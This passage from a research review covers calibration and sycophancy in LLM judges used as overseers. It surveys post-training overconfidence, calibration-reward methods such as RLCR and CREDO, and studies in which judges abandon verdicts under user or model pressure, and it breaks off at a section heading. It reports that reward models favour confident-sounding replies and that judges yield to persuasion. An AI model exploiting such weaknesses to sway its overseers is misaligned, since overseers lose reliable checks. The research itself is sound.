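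The comparison also put the probabilities at a disadvantage. Most of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and adjusting the temperature cannot lower it. An answer with a true probability of 0.95 would appear in all ten samples about 60% of the time. GPT-4's stated confidence still did better after temperature correction, but the correction used less information than real token probabilities would have provided.

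### Which stage of post-training does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed poorer calibration to instruction tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-7B on example requests and replies, and measured its calibration on ordinary text, facts and exam questions. Calibration generally got worse, and more so as the model went over the examples again. Replies written by another language model did more harm than more varied ones written by volunteers. Subsequent reinforcement learning caused no significant further damage, though the reward formula gives reason to expect it.

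Instruction tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it doesn't have to harm calibration. But the examples are few, and each request usually comes with a single reply. A model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can learn to treat the example reply as almost certain. Another reason for this near-certainty follows from Wagner and Abend's argument. If the replies are another model's best guesses, a model that imitates them well should be just as decisive.

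Zhu and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning is weaker than the one about instruction tuning. They began the reinforcement learning with a model whose calibration was already damaged, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their experiments showed that LoRA limits the harm from instruction tuning, so it may well have limited the harm from reinforcement learning too.

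*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later found the opposite. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

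Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions, at every size and with all three ways of measuring confidence. Newer results for Qwen3, described below, conflict with this finding. The likeliest explanation is that the studies posed their questions and extracted confidence differently.

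### Overconfidence in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of the answer letters. They also presented each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer, and either read the probability of "true" or had the model state a percentage. These are the calibration errors, where "after" means the post-trained model in its normal chat format:

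| Model | Answer letter, before | Answer letter, after | "True", before | "True", after | Stated %, before | Stated %, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
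| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Post-training made all three readouts worse in all six models. The error for the answer letters rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, of which the chat format accounted for only 2.7. Accuracy improved by almost 5 points over the same steps. In each family, the larger model's error on the answer letters rose by at most about half as much as the smaller model's. This is encouraging for larger overseers, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

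Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the probability of "true" was better calibrated than the stated percentage in every post-trained model. Tian and colleagues had found the reverse, probably mainly because they scored a model's confidence only in the answer it had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored its confidence in all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that writes "90%" for every option can do reasonably well on the older test and terribly on the newer one. The four percentages should add up to 100%, but when the model saw the options as its own answers, they added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on the readout. The newer test is closer to an overseer's job, because an overseer rates work that may well be wrong.

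Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message. Moving an answer from the user's message to the model's reply raised the probability of "true" by an average of 15.8 points, the stated percentage by 18.1, and confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" by 26.8. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The researchers contrast this bias with sycophancy, which would have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

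A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting work to a judge as someone else's, even when the judge produced it. But three in four of the MMLU options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved the scores. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, so it is not limited to multiple choice. The study did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether changing the speaker helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes it more cautious.

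### Reasoning models and rewards for being right

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers is now the standard way to train reasoning models. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained this way are systematically overconfident.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled replies to the same question. During training, the model's reasoning became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

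The variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3. The formula keeps cases in the same order when their probabilities bunch together like this. In practice, though, a small disturbance such as a change of wording can more easily reverse the order of two cases at 0.981 and 0.984 than two at 0.70 and 0.80. Rounding to two decimals would make the first pair identical.

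Under the reward formula, two replies with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If the reward depends only on the verdict, "Yes, 60% sure" and "Yes, 95% sure" earn the same reward, so training makes "Yes" more likely without favouring either level of confidence. Correctness rewards should therefore distort p(YES) directly and stated confidence only as a side effect, though such side effects are quite possible because the same weights produce both. Training can also score the stated confidence itself, but the standard correctness reward does not.

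### Rewards for sounding sure

An approval reward is not neutral in this way, because the grader also sees the stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' ratings. They took pairs of good and bad replies from RewardBench and added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared copies of each reply that differed only in this score.

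The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high confidence score, whether the reply was good or bad. When a bad reply had the high score and a good one had the low score, the reward models chose the bad reply much more often than they did without scores. A model trained with DPO, which can itself serve as a reward model, showed the same bias.

To illustrate the effect of this preference in training, suppose a judge gives a high confidence score to 80% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, and a high score adds 0.2 to the reward whether the verdict is correct or wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a high score by exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4. The judge then gives a high score to 97% of its correct verdicts and 83% of its wrong ones. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 14, which makes the scores much less useful for telling correct verdicts from wrong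 ones.

Leng and colleagues tested models on a set of common-sense questions. Two models with only instruction tuning stated a range of confidence levels, while their counterparts trained with reinforcement learning or DPO put most answers near the top of the scale. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with an ordinary reward model, accuracy generally rose, but stated confidence had a higher calibration error and a lower AUROC.

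The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current judges. The fall in AUROC matters more than the rise in calibration error. A developer can rescale scores that are uniformly too high, but rescaling can't separate a sound proof from a flawed one if the judge gives both "9 out of 10".

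## Can a judge be trained to report its uncertainty correctly?

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts does not train it to state its confidence accurately. A developer can train it to do so by scoring its stated confidence as well as its verdicts. This works well on cases like the training cases and less well on others, and it requires knowing the correct verdicts for the training cases.

### Proper scoring rules

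A scoring rule converts a reported probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if the average penalty is lowest when the report equals the true chance. The best-known example is the squared error, or Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the report and $a$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the true chance is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

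Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $q = p$. With a true chance of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0. The developer can train the judge on the outcomes of many such cases without knowing the true chance.

Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If a judge's actual probability is 0.7, the plain distance $|q-a|$ gives an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so training with it would lead the judge to exaggerate its confidence. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is proper.

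### Adding the penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier penalty with the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one earns −0.25. If the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That average rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right.

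The penalty alone would not have this effect, because a model could avoid it by writing an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty fails even when combined with the correctness reward, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues therefore require a penalty with an upper limit.

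They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed at least one of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA, calibration error | HotpotQA, AUROC | Other tasks, calibration error | Other tasks, AUROC |
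|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after a correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer, after a correctness reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier trained on checked answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with RLCR (62.1%) as with the correctness reward (63.0%). The token probabilities, which nobody had trained to express confidence, ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did but were badly overconfident. On the other tasks, RLCR was the best of the five on both measures, but its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

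RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but the reward matters more. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

*RL-ARC* reports a weaker result on mathematics from a separate run of RLCR. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.22 on mathematics and 0.20 elsewhere, compared with the 0.10 and 0.25 that Damani and colleagues had reported. The *RL-ARC* tests included problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, which may explain the higher error on mathematics. RLCR also reduced accuracy compared with an ordinary correctness reward, by 2 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 7 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the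 best possible model, which a real training run may not reach.

### Why stated confidence bunches

Training can lower a model's calibration error without making its stated confidence more informative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers received the same few high values as correct ones. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its calibration error fell as it shifted between a few frequently used values, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve.

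Its confidence therefore fell much less than its accuracy on harder problems. On the MinervaMath problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier Math500 problems, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing the confidence value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. Training then changes the logit of that value in proportion to

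$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "0.9" 99% of the time and "0.3" the other 1%. The Brier penalty averages 0.57 for "0.9" and 0.21 for "0.3", so "0.3" is much better. But training's push toward "0.3" is its probability times how far its penalty falls below the model's average, which is only 0.01 × 0.356 = 0.0036. The push would be 0.09 if the model wrote both values equally often. In practice, training compares small groups of replies to the same question, and 92% of groups of eight would contain no "0.3".

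Wang, Luo and colleagues address this with CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a checker marks the answers. The confidence target for each reply is halfway between the share of correct answers to that question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, its correct replies get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the model's accuracy on the question, and correct replies still get higher targets than wrong ones.

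Most of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model often gets a question right every time or never. CalibSFT trains on equal numbers of replies for each target value so that the model doesn't learn to use only the extremes. The model learns what confidence to report from all of these replies, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting RLCR from this model cut its calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of mathematics problems, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. Calibration error and AUROC also improved with the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Across the mathematics sets, the correlation between RLCR's mean confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96, so its confidence followed difficulty more closely. However, CalibSFT on its own lowered the AUROC on the non-mathematical questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so it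 is not a substitute for reinforcement learning.

### Training a probability instead of a written number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes doing without the written number. In its method, CREDO, the model reasons, answers and analyses its uncertainty. The developer then reads the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H and L, which have no other use:

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

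The confidence $c$ has the same form as p(YES), but training gives it a different meaning. CREDO minimises $(c-t)^2$, where the target $t$ mixes the reply's own result with the share of correct answers in its group, much as in CalibSFT. Because $c$ is a smooth function of the two logits, the gradient of this loss gives the direction and size of the correction for every reply. A written confidence such as "0.9" gets only a single score, which doesn't show whether 0.8 would have scored better, so the model has to find a better number by trial and error.

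Sampling a number also adds random error. If the true chance is 0.7 and the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its average Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. CREDO avoids this error because it reads $c$ without sampling.

The study compared CREDO with RLCR and an ordinary correctness reward, all using Qwen3-8B. When models trained on code answered mathematics questions, the calibration error was 0.117 for CREDO, 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for the correctness reward. For models trained and tested on mathematics, a developer could choose from 15 usable thresholds with RLCR's stated confidence and 372 with CREDO's readout. On the 80% of questions where each model was most confident, CREDO was right 96.2% of the time and RLCR 91.0%. Part of that lead comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

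Another test separates the effect of reading probabilities from the effect of training them. The researchers took the models that write their confidence as a number and, without further training, computed the expected value from the probabilities of the digits. In mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness reward and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR. The calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.199 to 0.192 for the correctness reward and from 0.159 to 0.163 for RLCR. Reading the probabilities can therefore recover distinctions that the written number loses, but it does not correct the number's miscalibration.

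This weakens Wagner and Abend's objection that an output probability is not an estimate of the truth, because the developer trained the probability of H to be such an estimate. The probability of a verdict token saturates after reasoning, but the probability of H need not, because the penalty lowers $c$ wherever similar conclusions are often wrong.

A developer choosing between stated and measured confidence is therefore partly choosing which one to train. A trained probability makes finer distinctions than a written number, but the developer needs access to the model's weights to train it and to its output probabilities to read it.

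### Training judges to predict preferences

All these models rated their own answers, whereas an overseer mostly rates the work of others. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to compare two answers, A and B, and write the probability that a rater would prefer B. The correct probability is the share of raters who prefer B, so a judge should write 0.5 when raters are evenly split.

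Gemini 2.5 Flash played the raters, using randomly chosen personas. In the supervised version, Li and colleagues used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the judge to write the share of votes for B. In the reinforcement learning version, they used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's stated probability of B and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. One vote per prompt is enough because the Brier penalty, $(q-y)^2$, is lowest on average when $q$ equals the true share of raters who choose B.

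These are some of the results on 1,000 new prompts with ten votes each:

| Judge and readout | Agreement with the majority | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, stated after reasoning | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.145 |
| Gemma-2-9B, verdict-token probability | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-2-9B, the same after temperature correction | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma-2-9B, stated after reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
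| Qwen2.5-7B, stated after reasoning | 72.4% | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdict-token probability | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the same after temperature correction | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stated after reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Adjusting a single temperature calibrated Gemma slightly better than training did. Training did make Gemma choose the right answer more often, which also lowered its Brier score. For Qwen, training improved both calibration and accuracy. It also reduced position bias. When the two answers were swapped, Qwen's verdict stayed the same in 65% of pairs with verdict-token probabilities and in 90% after training.

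Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on most measures, which Li and colleagues attribute to its wider variety of prompts. The two versions differed in method as well as data, so the comparison can't confirm that the prompts made the difference.

On PandaLM, a set of human-labelled comparisons, the trained Gemma agreed with the majority of raters 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. These figures measure agreement, not calibration. The labels also record which answer people preferred, so even a perfectly calibrated preference judge will favour a wrong answer if most raters do.

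### Does calibration last while another model learns?

A reward model has to score answers that keep changing as the model it trains learns. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a judge's calibration throughout such training. Their own company, FuturixAI, built the judge on Qwen3.8-27B. The judge reads a solution and is asked whether the final answer is correct. A trained output layer then gives a probability for each option, without writing any text.

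They ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities, and correct the result:

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. This is a temperature correction with an added shift $b$. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 marked answers from four older models, which gave 1.04 and −0.56, so a raw probability of 0.50 becomes about 0.36. They then kept both numbers fixed.

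The comparison judge was Qwen3.8-27B itself, using its verdict-token probabilities with the same prompt and correction procedure. Each judge was used in a separate run to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps, without access to the correct answers. Over the 25,600 solutions in each run, the calibration error was 0.074 for the company's judge and 0.141 for the verdict-token probabilities. The company's judge underestimated Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points throughout, and the other judge by 9 to 13. Neither underestimate changed much, so calibration lasted through training, but 100 steps is a short run.

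Better calibration did not clearly produce a better student. These are the accuracies on MATH500:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Verdict-token probability | 75.5% |
| Company's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the test's noise. The training method compares several solutions to the same problem, so adding the same amount to all their scores changes nothing, and ranking matters more than calibration. Each result comes from a single run. The judge was also about sixteen times the size of its student, while a future overseer may have to judge models as capable as itself.

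### From easy cases to hard ones

Overseers will matter most on problems harder than the ones they trained on. Agnihotri and Kapoor came close to testing this case when they repeated the training with only the 1,758 problems that the student usually got wrong. On average, the judge gave solutions a 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC was 0.89, down from 0.96 on the full set of problems.

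A change in the share of correct answers may explain much of the overconfidence. The answers used to fit the correction were right 36% of the time. The student did better than that on the full set, where the judge was slightly underconfident, and worse on the hard set, where the judge was overconfident. If this explanation is right, refitting the correction to the hard problems would help, as the researchers suggest, but it would not restore the judge's lost ability to rank answers.

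A judge can also be overconfident because it misses errors. When the same judge gave an answer a raw probability above 0.9, the answer was correct 87% of the time in mathematics but only 74% of the time in code. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge that reads code without running it can miss a case where the program fails. Fitting the correction to 100 marked programs lowered the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090, but it did not enable the judge to see those cases.

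Wang, Luo and colleagues found that stated confidence was also less well calibrated on harder problems. They trained Gemma 4 E2B on one collection of mathematics problems and tested it on others. With RLCR alone, the calibration error was 0.078 on Math500 and 0.303 on MinervaMath, the harder set. When they used CalibSFT before RLCR, the errors fell to 0.053 and 0.127, but the error on MinervaMath was still more than twice that on Math500.

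### The need for known outcomes

All of these methods depend on outcomes that someone can supply. RLCR and CREDO check each answer against a key, CalibSFT checks 50 answers per question, and preference judges need votes. Overseers will often judge work that has no answer key and that people cannot reliably check.

A few expensive checks can still be useful. If experts marked 100 of the hard mathematics solutions, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83/100}$, or about 0.04, which is precise enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 0.17 from a reported 0.28. But the 100 solutions must resemble the ones the overseer will judge. If experts mark only the solutions they find easy to check, the correction may fail on the rest.

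Unreliable marks are harder to deal with. Suppose half of a set of long proofs are sound, and graders accept all the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones, or 70% in total. If the judge cannot tell the proofs apart, the Brier penalty trains it to report a 0.7 probability that each proof is sound, even though only half are. A calibration test based on the same graders' marks would show no error.

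## Do probabilities resist flattery, pressure and gaming better than verdicts?

The calibration figures so far come from judges that nobody was trying to influence. When someone does try, p(YES) is no more resistant than the verdict, but it can show pressure too weak to change the verdict.

In an invented case, a judge is asked whether a solution is correct, and someone in the conversation insists that it is not. The effect is easiest to follow in log odds, where pressure simply adds or subtracts:

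| Pressure | Log odds of "Yes" | p(YES) | Written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

A developer can't tell from the verdict in the second row that anything is wrong. The 0.62 doesn't reveal it either, because an ordinary doubtful case can get the same probability. To detect the pressure, the developer has to have the same work judged without it and compare the resulting 0.88 with the 0.62. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) measures sycophancy this way, as the difference between a model's logit margins with and without a user's opinion in the prompt.

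The comparison should use log odds, because even a large shift in log odds barely changes a probability near 0 or 1. If the judge had started at log odds of 8, the stronger push would have lowered p(YES) only from 0.9997 to 0.996.

Repeated sampling can replace the token probabilities here. A hundred sampled verdicts under each condition would include about 88 approvals without pressure and 62 with it, a clear difference. Stated confidence is a weaker substitute, since *Pander Score* (2026) notes that the confidence models report depends on how they are asked and may not match the confidence of their ordinary replies.

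The paired comparison is more useful for testing a judge than for running one. If a developer can remove the pressure, they can just use the judgment made without it. Often they can't, because the pressure is mixed in with the work being judged. A claim like "I ran every test and they all passed" may sway a judge improperly, but it may also be information the judge needs.

### Measuring the push

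Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured probabilities and written answers on the same items. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from pretrained models to finished releases. Each question appeared with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". If $\hat{a}$ is the model's original answer and $x$ is the suggested one, the model's lead is

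$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. A suggestion can make $x$ the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In the invented case the lead is 2.0, so a push of 1.5 fails and one of 2.5 succeeds.

The models wrote their most probable letter in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two pretrained models that sometimes wrote no letter. The probabilities were therefore no more resistant to suggestions than the written answers, but they showed how far each suggestion had moved the model.

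A judge that seldom changes its verdict may do so only because it starts with a large lead, even if suggestions still push it toward another answer. Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the model family and the questions. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their pretrained versions, but only because of these larger leads. The suggestions pushed them at least as much.

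Some of the push came from repeating an answer, not from deference. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Developers who test a judge should therefore include a prompt that mentions the verdict neutrally, or they will mistake the effect of repetition for sycophancy.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) also tracked both answers and probabilities, in 22 models on 1,302 questions. When a supposed authority asserted a wrong answer, the weaker models lost confidence in the right answer and gained confidence in the wrong one, so the pressure shifted their probabilities as well as their answers.

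A large lead protects an answer much less once the model has given it and a user disagrees. Yao and colleagues sent "I think the answer is X" as a follow-up message. Post-trained models switched to the suggested answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. The OLMo-2 models switched on every question in the fifth with the largest leads, while Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. For most of these models, a high probability before the challenge did not indicate that the model would keep its answer.

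Yao and colleagues repeated part of the work with models of up to 72 billion parameters and found similar pushes at every size. However, all these models answered questions without reasoning, and none judged another model's work.

### How often judges change their verdicts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, is the broadest test of judges under pressure. It covered nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks such as deciding whether a reply is unsafe or whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It recorded only written verdicts, so it can't show how the judges' probabilities changed.

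After each judge's first verdict, the researchers challenged it for up to ten turns. Four of the challenges used fixed scripts. In the last, another model wrote new arguments in response to the judge's replies. These are the average percentages of verdicts that had changed:

| Challenge | Two-way verdict, turn 1 | Two-way verdict, turn 10 | Score from 1 to 5, turn 1 | Score from 1 to 5, turn 10 |
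|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Claimed agreement of other reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Arguments from another model | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

The scores look steadier partly because the study counts a score as changed only if it moves by at least two points. A fall from 4 to 3 does not count, but an expected score would show that fall and even smaller ones.

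The study's summary gives higher figures, 25% to 71% for scripted challenges and 62% to 91% for a persuading model. The first range matches the task averages for two-way verdicts under the most effective script, a claim that other reviewers agreed. The second also covers task averages and presumably counts an item if any of the three persuading models changed the verdict. The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the rates for scripted challenges were 5 to 13 points lower, but the persuading models changed verdicts just as often.

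On the datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those under pressure from a persuading model. These figures are consistent with challenges that contain little information about which verdicts are mistaken. A judge that is right 70% of the time and changes its verdicts at random would also make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction, so the figures don't show that pressure singles out correct verdicts.

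Asking a judge the same question again was a poor test of how well it would resist pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine judges when the researchers repeated a question or made a trivial change, reversing only 2% of its verdicts, but it reversed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine judges better predicted how often an item's verdict changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for repeating the question to one judge. A developer without token probabilities could therefore flag vulnerable verdicts by asking several different models.

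### Giving way on what one cannot check

Judges may also give in because they can't tell who is right. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied this in eight assistants, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. A user pushed a fixed answer for three turns, and two other models labelled the replies. The assistants ended up endorsing a wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about established facts.

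Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with logic puzzles. They wrote two questions for each puzzle, and a solver program computed the smallest number of clues needed to refute the wrong answer the user would push. When one clue was enough, the assistants adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations. When it took 12 or 16 clues, they adopted it in 48.0%.

The researchers then split the harder puzzle questions into those an assistant could reliably solve and those it could not. Assistants gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about questions they could not. Most of the time, therefore, they yielded because they were unsure of the answer. The user's tone mattered little, though plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals.

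This result is worrying for oversight, although Yang and colleagues did not test judges. An overseer that can't verify a long proof is in the same position as an assistant with an unsolved puzzle, and the confident party may be the model that wrote the proof. The overseer's p(YES) before any pressure could help, since a value near 0.5 would indicate that it had little basis for resisting. This only works if training has not already pushed the probability toward 0 or 1.

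### Training, scale and reasoning

Researchers often say that preference training makes models yield more, while scale and reasoning make them yield less. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, are a main source for this. They assigned 17 models positions on debate topics, and had a user disagree four times without giving a reason. For some of the models, they also compared pretrained and post-trained versions. The table shows how often each version kept its position after the first objection, among the debates where it had accepted the position to begin with:

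| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.1% | 100% |

The harm from post-training is large in two of the smaller models, slight in the next two and absent in the largest. Among the post-trained Qwen2.5 models, the 7B model gave up its position almost at once on average, while the 72B model held it for nearly all five turns. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 held out for 4.85 turns, compared with 4.16 for DeepSeek-V3. But these models were defending assigned positions, so the test measures obedience to the original instruction as well as resistance to the user.

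Older studies reached different conclusions. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger pretrained models agreed more. Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this agreement to human preference data, because people tend to reward it.

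Yao and colleagues think these studies measured two behaviors. All their pretrained models gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version changed its answers more often than its pretrained version did. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain.

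Preference training alone does not explain the difference either. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised training yielded most, and preference optimisation then reduced the effect. In OLMo-2, yielding increased at every stage. It is therefore safer to say that post-training can increase yielding in conversation than to blame preference training in particular.

The evidence on reasoning is more encouraging. In *Jagged Judges*, the three judges that reasoned before answering kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts, averaged over all the challenges, while the other six kept 42% to 70%. Grok-4.1 kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without it. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem. Luna solved 24% of the harder puzzles without reasoning and 98% with it, so it no longer had to rely on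 the user's answer. Sonnet's improvement is less certain, because some of its replies on the hardest problems exceeded the length limit and were left out of the results.

### When pressure changes the reasoning

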